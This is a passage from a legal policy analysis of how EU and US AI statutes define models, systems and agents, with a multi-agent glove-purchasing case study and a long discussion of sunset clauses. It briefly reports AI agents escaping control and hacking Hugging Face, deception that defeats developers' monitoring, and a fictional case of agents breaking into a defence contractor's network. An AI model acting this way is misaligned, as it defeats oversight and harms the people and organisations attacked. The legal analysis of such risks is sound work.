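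The team is clearly an AI system under Article 3(1), but it is not a general-purpose AI system under Article 3(66) because it is not based on a general-purpose AI model. The EU could regulate it for particular uses, such as hiring, but could not place it in the systemic risk tier. Regulating systems instead of models doesn't help if the law's definition of the system still depends on the model.

The FRONTIER Act might cover a team of models by accident, if a court read "artificial intelligence model" as any machine-based system. Sun and colleagues advise legislators to extend a law's scope openly or coin a new term rather than stretch the word "model". A statute could, for example, cover "a model, or a combination of models offered as one product". A customer who assembled a team from different companies' models could report incidents, but only the original developers could secure the weights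 or explain the training.

### The continual learner

The continual learner does not fit the OECD's description of a model as having parameters that usually stay fixed. Sun and colleagues dropped that condition from their final definition, so the learner's current weights still count as a model, but they do not say when a change to the weights produces a new model. The European Commission treats the learner as the same model for life. This keeps the developer's duties in place, but the weights that evaluators tested may have changed by the following day.

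A system is easier to follow over time than a model, because it keeps its provider and usually its name and interface while the weights change. Article 3(1) also expressly allows for adaptation. However, the Act's definition of a substantial modification covers only changes that the provider did not foresee or plan for in its initial assessment. A provider could therefore say that it had planned for the system to learn, even if it did not know what the system would learn.

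Evidence about the system goes out of date as quickly as evidence about the model. Either kind of law would have to require repeated tests, perhaps monthly or after a set amount of further training. If 1,000 customers' copies learned separately, the provider would also have to know which copies to test, and the law would have to specify who is responsible for each agent instance.

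## Applying the rules to AI agents and groups of agents

Customers' copies of a continual learner diverge because each copy keeps training. Copies of an ordinary model share the same weights, but their risks can also differ greatly once people run them as agents with different tasks and powers. Some scholars therefore want the law to attach duties to each running copy (an "agent instance") or to whoever runs it.

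### What an agent adds to a model

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by taking actions with little supervision. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) compares agents to "autopilots" and language models to "copilots" that produce content on request.

A developer turns a model into an agent by giving it a goal and connecting it to tools, such as a web browser or a payment account. A memory stores notes between steps or sessions. Permissions determine which files the agent can open and how much money it can spend. The agent may then work for hours before anybody looks at the result.

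Small error rates matter more over long tasks. If each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious mistake, a 20-step task has a 98 percent chance of finishing without one, but a 1,000-step task has only a 37 percent chance. Real agents do better because they correct many of their own mistakes.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 instances of one model. If 999 of them summarise documents and one can pay invoices, nearly all the financial risk comes from that one, but a law about models treats them all alike. Risk also depends on an agent's surroundings. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran a small office shop and lost money. A later version, with better models and a second agent as chief executive, did much better at Anthropic. At the Wall Street Journal's offices, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a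 PlayStation 5.

Two programs can also cause problems together that neither would cause alone. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used simple programs to price the same biology book. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the rival's price, and the other at about 1.27 times. Each round raised both prices by about 27 percent, and the more expensive copy reached $23.7 million before anyone intervened.

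*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, distinguishes miscoordination (agents with a shared goal fail to work together), conflict between agents with different goals, and collusion, such as price-fixing. Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* focuses on agents from different companies. A single company can at least monitor all of its own agents, but when several companies are involved, the relevant information is spread among them.

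### Sixty orders of gloves

Suppose a medical supplies firm builds a purchasing agent on another company's frontier model, adding a memory of past orders and tools for e-mail and payment. The firm lets the agent spend up to $50,000 per order and hire agents from other firms. To buy $50,000 of surgical gloves, the agent hires a forecasting agent, which predicts prices from the number of orders in the market, and a broker agent, which splits large purchases into small ones to get better prices.

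1. The broker agent divides the purchase into 40 orders from different sellers.
2. The forecasting agent counts 40 new orders and predicts a shortage.
3. The purchasing agent has instructions to stock up before shortages, so it buys another $50,000 of gloves.
4. The broker agent divides that purchase too, and the forecast rises again.

By Monday the agents have completed 60 purchases for $3 million. The firm keeps the first, resells the other 59 for 40 percent of their $2.95 million cost, and loses $1.77 million. Every agent stayed within its instructions. The purchasing agent would have bought gloves only once without the forecasts, and the forecasting agent would have counted one order instead of 40 without the broker agent.

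### The gloves under the EU AI Act

According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Act's existing definitions of a system and a general-purpose model are enough to cover agents, which are not a separate category. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, also concluded in a 2025 study that the Act regulates both the model and the agent built on it. The study, which Staes-Polet (2025) presented in *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, matches possible safeguards to the Act's articles and divides the safeguards among the companies involved.

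In the glove case, the company that trained the model is the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk. The supplies firm is the provider of the purchasing agent and also its deployer, the Act's term for whoever uses a system under their own authority. Adding memory and tools involves no training, so the firm does not become a provider of the model. The other two firms are providers of their own agents. It is less clear whether the supplies firm is also the deployer of the agents that its agent hired, because no person chose them.

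The model's provider had to evaluate it before release. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, this includes testing the model with tools and as part of an agent. The provider must always consider four risks (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), but a series of unnecessary glove orders doesn't fit well under any of them.

The purchasing agent probably did not need its own assessment, since buying supplies is not one of the Act's high-risk uses. That could change if the firm sold it as an assistant for any office task. Gardhouse and colleagues report that, under draft Commission guidelines from May 2026, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone would not be enough if such uses remained feasible and foreseeable.

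Nobody had to assess the three agents together. Under the code of practice, providers should consider collusion and failures of coordination with other AI systems. But Gardhouse and Oueslati point out in *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* that the code gives no guidance on how to reduce risks that arise only between agents, or on whether model providers are responsible for them. The model's provider could hardly have tested this group, because the purchasing agent assembled it long after the model's release.

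The loss probably does not have to be reported either. Providers of high-risk systems and of the most advanced models must report serious incidents, such as deaths or serious harm to property, but a bad purchase is unlikely to qualify. Suppose instead that the orders caused a real shortage and patients died of infections. The model's provider would have to report the deaths if it could establish a causal link to its model. Gardhouse and colleagues expect such links to be hard to establish for agents, because several components may contribute to the harm and different companies hold the evidence.

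The Act's transparency rules clearly apply to agents. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* lists agents among the systems whose providers must make sure that people know they are dealing with AI. According to Conventus Law, the Commission considered adding rules about agents to the Omnibus but decided against it. The Commission's draft guidelines went further than the Act by requiring an agent to identify itself wherever contact with a person is reasonably foreseeable. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) cleared the text in July, but the guidelines apply only once the Commission formally adopts them in all EU languages.

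A glove salesperson would therefore learn that an e-mail came from an AI agent. Knowing this would not have prevented the loss, because the forecasting agent needed to detect that all the orders came from one buyer.

Under the Act, each company is largely responsible only for its own product. If the forecasting agent used another supplier's database of orders, that supplier would usually be neither a model provider nor a system provider, and contracts would mostly define its role. The Act gives injured parties no right to sue, so the supplies firm would have to seek compensation under other laws.

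Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the main problem is "regulatory fit", because the Act covers agents but relies on somebody being able to assess a fixed product and trace its risks to particular companies. The glove case partly supports this. The Act exists mainly to protect people like the patients in the second version, rather than a firm that loses its own money on gloves. Even in the second version, only the model's provider might have to report anything.

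### The gloves under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act

American frontier law would cover only the company that trained the model, out of the four involved, assuming that the two hired agents run on small models. Gardhouse and colleagues write that California and New York have shifted the basis for stricter duties from the technology to the developer, which could miss capable agents run by small companies. The contrast with the EU is weaker than that suggests, because a company must still train a frontier model to count as a frontier developer.

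The loss is far below the $1 billion that both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act require for a catastrophic risk based on property damage. Even a $2 billion loss would probably not count, because the model must also do one of a few listed things, which don't include buying too many gloves. If an agent had lied to sellers to get the gloves on credit, that could be "theft by false pretense", which both texts mention. But if the broker agent told the lies, the frontier model's developer could argue that its own model had done nothing criminal.

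These provisions still describe agents better than most other parts of the law. They cover crimes committed without "meaningful human oversight", escapes from control, and deception that defeats the developer's monitoring. Neither text defines "meaningful". An employee who has to approve 400 actions an hour has nine seconds for each, and a court might reasonably decide that those approvals did not amount to meaningful oversight.

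In California, loss of control of a frontier model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, according to the text on Counsel Stack. The July version of the FRONTIER Act that the U.S. House of Representatives received has no such condition. The bill would also require the developer to tell law enforcement within 24 hours if an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, in addition to filing the usual report within 72 hours.

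The glove purchases are probably not a loss of control, because the supplies firm could have switched off its agent at any time. If they were, the model's developer would have to report them, but it might never hear about them. The firm could report them voluntarily, since the bill lets any member of the public do so.

Developers also run agents themselves. Under the bill, large frontier developers would normally send the regulator a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. These summaries could cover cases like the escape of the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face.

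*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) objects that SB 53 does not explain how to attribute an escape when one model runs as millions of instances. This gap matters little for reporting, because a developer can describe a thousand escaped agents in one report, but it matters more when the developer has to find and stop the right instances.

There seems to be little American guidance on who is responsible for groups of agents. The federal testing body CAISI published a paper in March 2026 on the challenges of monitoring AI after deployment, but the paper creates no duties.

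### Identifiers, logs, permissions and registration

Kolt argues that people will not trust agents with important work unless others can see what the agents do, and discusses proposals for identifiers, activity logs and real-time monitoring. Arbel and colleagues also propose a public register. Each entry would name an agent's owner and hold a public key, a code anyone can use to check the agent's digital signature. The register could also list permissions, for example that an agent may commit its owner to at most $10,000, in one market, until a certain date. A seller's software could check the entry in a fraction of a second, much as web browsers check that a site is genuine.

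| Measure | Effect in the glove case |
|---|---|
| Identifier on every order | The forecasting agent could have counted each set of 40 orders as one buyer's |
| Permission to spend at most $100,000 a week | The buying would have stopped after two purchases, with a loss of $30,000 |
| Activity log | The firm could have reconstructed the cycle on Monday |
| Public register | Sellers could have found out whom to call about the unusual orders |

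The spending limit is the easiest of these measures to introduce, and the firm could have set it without any new law. Identifiers are harder because they work only if many companies use the same system. The broker agent would also have had to pass on the buyer's identity, which some buyers may prefer to hide to get better prices.

Arbel and colleagues call linking an agent's actions to a responsible person "thin" identity. They also want "thick" identity, which would sort AI systems into lasting units with consistent goals, so that the law could penalise the AI itself. They propose the A-corp, a company that people own and AI agents run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. The agents running an A-corp would need its money and computing power to achieve their goals, so they would have reasons to obey the law and to keep out agents with different goals.

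This depends on AI agents responding to the threat of losing assets much as human managers do. Arbel and colleagues point out that agents already change their plans when a method is slow or expensive, but that is fairly weak evidence about how an agent would respond to a possible lawsuit next year. An A-corp might also own too little to pay for the harm it causes. Sellers could check its assets before dealing with it, but a pedestrian hit by its delivery robot would have had no chance to do so. This is one reason Arbel and colleagues would eventually make registration compulsory for agents that deal with the public.

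### Duties on whoever runs the agent

A law could instead put the duties on the operator. Kolt suggests dividing liability according to each company's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to pay for it. In the glove case, most of the responsibility would probably fall on the supplies firm, which set a limit per order but no weekly limit. The forecasting firm might bear some for not checking whether orders came from the same buyer. The model's developer has the most money but had little chance to prevent this loss.

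Kolt also warns against copying the ordinary law of agency, under which people's responsibility for their human agents depends partly on how much they control them. If the same rule applied to AI agents, an operator could reduce its liability by supervising them less. A duty to supervise would remove that incentive.

Record-keeping duties could be specific. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that issues a refund. The company may later have to show which model ran, what data the agent used, which policy allowed the payment and who could have stopped it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends that providers start with an inventory of an agent's actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. If the agent later hires other agents, that inventory would not include them, so the operator would also need a rule about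 which agents its own agent may hire.

### Objections to regulating the instance

One objection to registering every instance of an agent is that there are too many. Arbel and colleagues note that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, can direct up to 100 sub-agents on a single task. If a firm starts 200 tasks a day and each uses 17 instances, it creates more than 1.2 million instances a year. Computers already carry out billions of similar checks on websites every day, so they can easily issue that many identifiers. But no regulator could inspect the instances individually. The EU's AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025. Registering operators, and perhaps types of agent, would be much more manageable.

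Many instances also exist for only a few minutes. In a fictional example by Arbel and colleagues, the FBI investigates a break-in to a defence contractor's network, but some of the AI agents involved were deleted months earlier. An operator can also copy an agent with all or only part of its memory, making it unclear which copy is the original. Requiring operators to keep logs for several years would deal with most of these problems, whichever copy acted.

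Those logs would create a privacy problem. According to *AI Agents*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, an agent's memory can build up a profile of its user. A complete log for a personal assistant might include medical appointments, purchases and messages to friends. Real-time government monitoring would be worse for privacy. The law could let operators keep the logs and hand over only the relevant part after an incident, though investigators would then notice patterns across companies more slowly.

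Ordinary liability law already does much of what a special rule for agents would do. The supplies firm bears its own loss and can sue the other firms if they broke a contract, so a special rule would mainly provide better evidence. Liability works less well when the victims are strangers or the harm is too large for anyone to pay for. Liability law also varies between countries. The review *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) criticises scholarship on agents for relying on common law ideas and leaving out civil law and other traditions.

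Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, recommends that governments gather evidence through supervised trials before they write prescriptive rules for agents. This is sensible for something as ambitious as the A-corp, but less convincing for logging requirements, because much of the evidence about agents will disappear without logs.

### Does an agent rule depend less on architecture?

A rule for agents can depend much less on architecture than a rule for models. It could cover any automated system that spends money, sends messages or controls machines without a person approving each action. A regulator applying it to a simulation-trained agent would not need to decide whether a simulator is a data set. A team of specialists would count as one agent if one operator ran it. Each customer's copy of a continual learner would be a separate instance from the start. The frugal learner would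 be covered whenever somebody ran it as an agent.

Such a rule would also cover the pricing programs of 2011 and many thermostats, so it would need a threshold. The threshold could depend on the agent's powers, such as how much it may spend or whether it can control a power grid. Operators set these powers, so they would know before starting an agent whether the law applied.

Drafters could still make the rules for agents depend on architecture. Staes-Polet defines an agent technically, as a general-purpose model with extra software around it, and operationally, by its autonomy and ability to affect the world. A statute that used the technical definition would have the same gaps as the laws about models. Record-keeping rules could cause a similar problem. A log of separate tool calls suits an agent built on a language model, but a robot that adjusts its motors hundreds of times a second would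 need a different kind of record.

Rules for agents also start too late for some dangers, such as the theft of a model's weights, because they apply only once somebody gives a model a task. Registration is unlikely to help after a theft, because it relies on the thief to register the copies.

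## The case for narrow rules that expire

A rule for agents, like a rule for models, has to describe a technology that is still changing. A legislature could write rules only for existing AI, say so openly, and add a sunset clause, which ends the rules on a set date. Neither the EU AI Act nor SB 53 has a sunset clause, but a draft bill released in Congress in June 2026 had several.

### The argument

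On this view, SB 53's definition of a foundation model is a good description of the most advanced AI of 2025, and its main fault is that it has no end date. The argument has four premises:

1. Nobody can foresee how developers will build the most advanced AI in five or ten years.
2. Wording broad enough for every possibility also burdens research that the law was not meant for.
3. A deadline makes the legislature look at the law again.
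4. A short gap without rules does less harm than an obsolete rule that nobody removes.

Paul Ohm's case for naming technologies depends on legislators taking a second look, and a deadline is supposed to guarantee one.

In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) apply this reasoning to AI. They compare durable statutes about particular AI techniques to "pouring wet cement during an earthquake", because companies organise themselves around a statute and inertia then keeps it in place. They would leave most harms to the courts, under old doctrines such as negligence and defamation, and fill the remaining gaps with temporary statutes. Supporters of a rule would have to show that it works before the legislature renewed it. Frazier has suggested a two-year term.

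The best example is the rule, described in Frazier's *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, that truckers must set out warning triangles when they stop on the road. Its drafters assumed that every truck has a driver. A company with driverless trucks might have to pay somebody to sit in the cab just to set out the triangles, even though warning lights on the truck would be enough. The assumption resembles the one behind "trained on a broad data set", and the trucking rule has no end date that would force anyone to reconsider it.

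Companies may object that they cannot plan around a law that might expire. In *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations*, Ranchordás (2015) answers that some temporary uncertainty may be necessary to keep laws current as society changes, and that this gives people enough certainty in the long run.

### Foresight and the burden on research

Nobody can foresee the next architecture, which supports neutral wording at least as well as narrow wording. The placeholder in Executive Order 14110, for example, had no data condition that could go out of date.

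Dickinson and Frazier argue that neutral wording also has hidden assumptions. They point to the Copyright Act's phrase "now known or later developed", which they say courts have struggled to apply to AI. This seems a poor example, because the phrase concerns the medium that holds a work, and a computer file plainly qualifies. The main difficulty has been that the Act requires a human author, as a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025).

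Writing a narrow rule also means predicting that developers will keep building frontier AI in the same way until the rule expires, which is easier to predict over three years than over thirty. An expiry date does little to keep compute thresholds current, though, because better algorithms can make a fixed number badly outdated within three years. Even a temporary law therefore needs to give someone the power to change the number.

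The evidence on burdens is also mixed. Dickinson and Frazier complain that many more models than legislators intended will soon pass the compute thresholds. That problem comes from using a fixed number, and a narrower category would not solve it. Frazier also reports that large American companies spent about $16 million each to comply with the EU's data protection law, while medium-sized businesses spent $3 million, a heavier burden for their size. But SB 53's revenue test already exempts smaller companies from most of its duties, and removing its data set condition would not bring any other model known to exist under the law. Broad wording is more worrying in a law with no size test, or in one that can send people to prison, such as the Sanders–Casar bill.

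### What legislatures do when the deadline arrives

Research on sunset clauses offers more theory than evidence. *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2017) still noted a lack of empirical work. *Effectiveness of sunset legislation and review clauses* (Wegrich, Shergold and colleagues, 2005), an earlier study of nine countries and the EU, found that the clauses had done little to reduce regulatory burdens.

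Wegrich and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. A deadline formally puts the burden of proof on a rule's supporters, but it also gives them notice to organise. The agency that runs the programme, the groups that benefit from it and the politicians who passed it all know the subject and want to keep the rule, while officials who want less regulation in general have no comparable allies.

American federal laws show a wider range of outcomes:

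| Law | First end date | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|
| Assault weapons ban (1994) | September 2004 | Let it lapse |
| Internet Tax Freedom Act (1998) | October 2001 | Renewed it several times, then made it permanent in 2016 |
| Patriot Act, 16 surveillance provisions (2001) | December 2005 | Made 14 permanent in 2006, and let the other two lapse in March 2020 |
| Chemical facility security programme (2006) | October 2009 | Renewed it repeatedly, then let it lapse in July 2023 |
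| Section 702 foreign surveillance (2008) | December 2012 | Renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024, with changes |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act (2015) | September 2025 | Let it lapse for six weeks, then revived it for a short time |

The best support for the argument is Section 702, which lets intelligence agencies compel American communications companies to help monitor foreigners abroad. Two surveillance courts had ruled that one company, whose name remains secret, fell outside the definition of a communications provider. When the law came up for renewal in April 2024, Congress widened the definition to include companies with access to the equipment that carries or stores messages. Civil liberties groups thought the new wording much too broad, but the deadline had given Congress an occasion to change a definition that left out a kind of business.

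The Internet Tax Freedom Act is a closer parallel to recent AI bills because it stopped states from acting. It barred new state taxes on internet access for three years. The original definition of internet access excluded telecommunications services, so some states taxed broadband that ran over telephone lines. Congress corrected this when it renewed the Act in 2004. Congress kept extending the three-year bar and eventually made it permanent.

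The assault weapons ban had an unusually specific definition. It identified rifles partly by features such as bayonet mounts and flash suppressors, and manufacturers sold similar rifles without them. The ban's expiration date gave Congress a chance to improve the wording, but Congress was too divided over gun control to renew the ban in any form.

These cases suggest that renewal depends on who wants the law and how hard they push for it, though they don't establish how often sunset clauses work. Security agencies supported the Patriot Act's powers. Some of the world's richest companies would oppose a frontier AI law, so the advantage that Wegrich and colleagues found for a rule's defenders might be smaller or even reversed.

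### Two lapses in security law

The chemical programme let the Department of Homeland Security inspect sites with dangerous chemicals and check their workers against a terrorist watch list. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate. The department's authority ended on July 28.

Until then, its inspectors had visited about 160 sites a month and found at least one security gap in more than a third of them. At that rate, a year's lapse meant roughly 1,900 missed inspections and more than 600 sites with security gaps that nobody pointed out. Companies could keep their safeguards voluntarily, and many probably did. Congress had still not revived the programme more than two years later.

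The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act protects companies from certain lawsuits when they share details of cyberattacks with each other and the government. It expired on September 30, 2025, the day before a government shutdown began. Congress revived it on November 12 in the funding law that ended the shutdown, but only until the end of January 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that a long-term renewal was still stalled, partly because of political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency.

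Both laws lapsed even though Congress had not concluded that they were obsolete. The House vote to extend the chemical programme was almost unanimous, and renewal of the cyber law was delayed partly because of a different activity of the same government department. A legislature that sets an end date cannot ensure that any gap will be short, which is a serious problem for the premise that a short gap does little harm.

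### A lapse during fast AI progress

The harm from a gap in a frontier AI law would depend on which duty lapsed. Large developers published safety frameworks before any law required them to, and most would probably leave them online if the law lapsed. Losing mandatory incident reports would be worse, because companies have less reason to volunteer bad news. Losing an emergency power to stop a dangerous model would be worst. Developers could release a whole generation of new models during a six-month gap, and renewing the law would not recall a model that people had already downloaded.

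Companies may also delay releases until a temporary law expires. A developer with a model ready two weeks before the end date could hold it back and avoid the report due at release, though waiting four months would cost it far more in lost sales. Ignoring the law would still be risky, because federal law preserves penalties for violations committed before a statute expires unless the statute says otherwise.

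Auditors have a similar problem. A new firm that plans to inspect frontier models has to hire scarce experts and build secure facilities, and investors may not fund it if the duty to hire auditors might end two years after it opens. Frazier concedes that vague sunset clauses leave companies uncertain, and proposes clear criteria for renewal. These would help, but legislators can ignore them, as the vote on the chemical programme suggests.

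LawAI, a legal research organisation, recommends "radical optionality", in which governments avoid heavy regulation for now but quickly build the institutions, information channels and legal powers they might need later. This approach starts from the same uncertainty as the case for expiry but leads to a different design. The burdensome rules could be temporary, while the expert agency and the incident reports should last, because legislators need both to decide what to do when the rules expire.

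### The three-year clause in the Great American AI Act

The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have barred states from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. The bar would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the bar could displace the three state frontier laws. Roll Call reported that it would also displace a California law on publishing summaries of training data. States could still have regulated how people used AI after its release.

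The three-year period was shorter than the ten years in an earlier attempt to ban state AI laws. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in 2025 to remove that ban from a larger bill. Safety groups still objected to the shorter period. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the proposal a "generational mistake" that would turn state protections into a federal ceiling.

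The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives an end date only for the bar on state laws. The U.S. House draft itself applied the same three-year limit to the transparency duties, the outside audits and the Commerce Department's power to make transparency rules. The whistleblower protections had no end date.

Suppose the draft had become law on January 1, 2027. The first audit contracts would have been due by January 2028, with another round every six months. CAISI's director would have sent Congress recommendations on three definitions in January 2028 and January 2029. The three terms included "frontier model" but, as in California's review, not "foundation model". The third set of recommendations would have been due on January 1, 2030, the day the provisions expired, so Congress would have had to decide using two reports and a short record of audits.

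If Congress had then done nothing, the state laws would probably have come back into force. In *Tua v. Carriere* (1886), the Supreme Court held that a state insolvency law suspended by a federal bankruptcy statute revived when Congress repealed that statute. Unless the states had repealed their own laws, developers would still have had duties in California, New York and Illinois. This makes expiry much less dangerous than it would be if no other law applied.

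Ending the duties and the bar together also gave both sides a reason to negotiate, since developers would want to keep the bar and safety groups would want to keep the duties. But Congress might renew only the bar. The internet tax law shows that a temporary limit on the states can outlast its original term by many years.

A difference in wording could have left a gap in regulation even before the end date. The draft's duties applied to models trained on "a broad data set", but its bar on state laws covered any model whose parameters a machine learning process had calculated "on training data". If a court had decided that a simulation-trained agent's experience counted as training data but not as a broad data set, the agent's developer would have had no federal duties under those provisions, and no state could have regulated the agent's development.

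The July bill dropped this approach. The U.S. House of Representatives text sets no end date for its bar on new state duties, and the duties on developers no longer expire after three years. But emergency orders do expire. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a provisional order to restrict a dangerous model would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the Secretary of Commerce could renew the final order only on a new finding of danger. Expiry works better for these orders than for a statute because one official can renew a final order in time, without a vote in Congress.

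### Temporary laws as experiments

Some scholars treat temporary laws as a way to gather evidence. In experimental legislation, a legislature tries a rule for a limited time, often on a limited group, and evaluates it before deciding whether to extend it. In *The Innovation State*, Ranchordás (2015) accepts that the real world is not a laboratory but argues that, with objective evaluation, "some facts will be better than none". In *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes*, Ranchordás (2021) warns that poor design limits what anyone can conclude from such experiments.

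Frontier AI laws are hard to test by experiment because the main harm is rare. Suppose that without a law there is a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe each year, and that the law halves it. The chance of no catastrophe in three years is 97.0 percent without the law and 98.5 percent with it, so legislators would learn almost nothing about whether the law works from three years without a catastrophe. Dickinson and Frazier want a rule to be renewed only if evidence supports it, but if that evidence had to prove that the rule reduced catastrophes, even an excellent law would fail the test.

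Evaluators could still learn whether auditors found real problems and whether companies fixed them. They could also test the definition by listing the most capable AI systems at the end of the period and checking which ones the law covered. A sunset review is therefore a better test of whether a definition still fits than of whether the duties have prevented a catastrophe.

### Reviews, delayed starts and event triggers

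A mandatory review is gentler than an expiry date because the law stays in force while somebody examines it. The EU's Article 112 reviews and California's yearly review are examples. The effects of reviews vary greatly. Frazier reports that nine federal agencies analysed more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006 and changed few of them. In a later study of 22 agencies, 90 percent of reviews led to revised, clarified or deleted text. Frazier infers that statutes probably contain many mistakes too. That may be true, but agencies often choose to review rules they already suspect are faulty, which would raise the percentage.

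Expiry puts more pressure on legislators than review does, but it can create too much work. In 2023 the British government planned to let thousands of laws inherited from the EU expire at the end of the year unless ministers chose to keep them. The government abandoned the plan under pressure over the number of laws and the time needed to review them, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Controversial sunset date scrapped from Retained EU Law Bill* (2023). A single AI law would be easier to handle, but a sunset clause in every state AI law would give legislators constant deadlines. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy's *Sunset clauses and post-legislative scrutiny*, which draws on emergency laws from the Covid-19 pandemic, treats proper reviews as central to whether sunset clauses work.

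Legislators can also delay a law's start. Frazier recommends "sunrise clauses", under which a regulator must show that it has enough staff and expertise before its rules take effect. This would prevent a regulator from collecting safety reports that nobody there can evaluate. But opponents could then block the law by refusing to fund the regulator. Legislators can reduce that risk by starting simple duties, such as incident reports, at once and delaying only the audits.

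An event could trigger the expiry instead of a date. For a frontier AI law, the event might be the release of a model that falls outside the definition but matches the best models inside it. Gangur, in *A Framework for Conditional Sunset Clauses*, sorts such clauses by how certain people can be that the event has happened:

| Type | How people learn of the event | Possible example for AI |
|---|---|---|
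| Formal | An official legal source | A notice from the Commerce Department in the Federal Register |
| Semi-formal | Other public information from an authority | Test results on CAISI's website |
| Non-formal | Possibly a private body, and possibly not in public | A research group's ranking of models |

The formal type suits frontier AI best, because developers need to know exactly when their duties change. A private ranking would be faster, but the group that publishes it would in effect decide when a law ends. American courts might not allow that, since in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set binding labour terms for others.

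A rule that expires on a fixed date may end too early or too late, whereas one that expires after a specified event can end when its definition has failed. But that failure also means dangerous AI may exist outside the definition, which makes it a bad time for the law to end. It would be safer for the event to trigger a switch from the narrow definition to a broader one.

### When an end date makes sense

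The same reasoning applies to dates. A statute could define a foundation model in SB 53's terms until the end of 2029, and then cover any AI model above the compute threshold. If the legislature did nothing, the definition would become broader and the duties would continue. Developers who disliked the broader definition would have a strong reason to ask legislators to revisit it, and they have the money and expertise to do so. Some weather models might eventually fall under the law by default, but their developers could ask for an exemption.

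Legislators may reject such a clause because they want the whole law to be temporary. Wegrich and colleagues found that governments have used sunset clauses to win approval for controversial bills, including counterterrorism laws. A temporary frontier AI law is usually better than none, since a lapse would only return the country to where it would have been without the law. It would help to set an end date that doesn't fall in the middle of a budget fight, and to let the President extend the law once by six months. Such an extension would have covered the six-week gap in the cyber law, though not the years without chemical inspections.

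This reasoning fails if the temporary law also bars the states from acting. If the law's definition misses a new kind of AI, the country could be worse off than with no federal law, because California could not regulate it until the bar expired. A bar on state laws should therefore cover no more AI than the federal duties do and end no later than they do.
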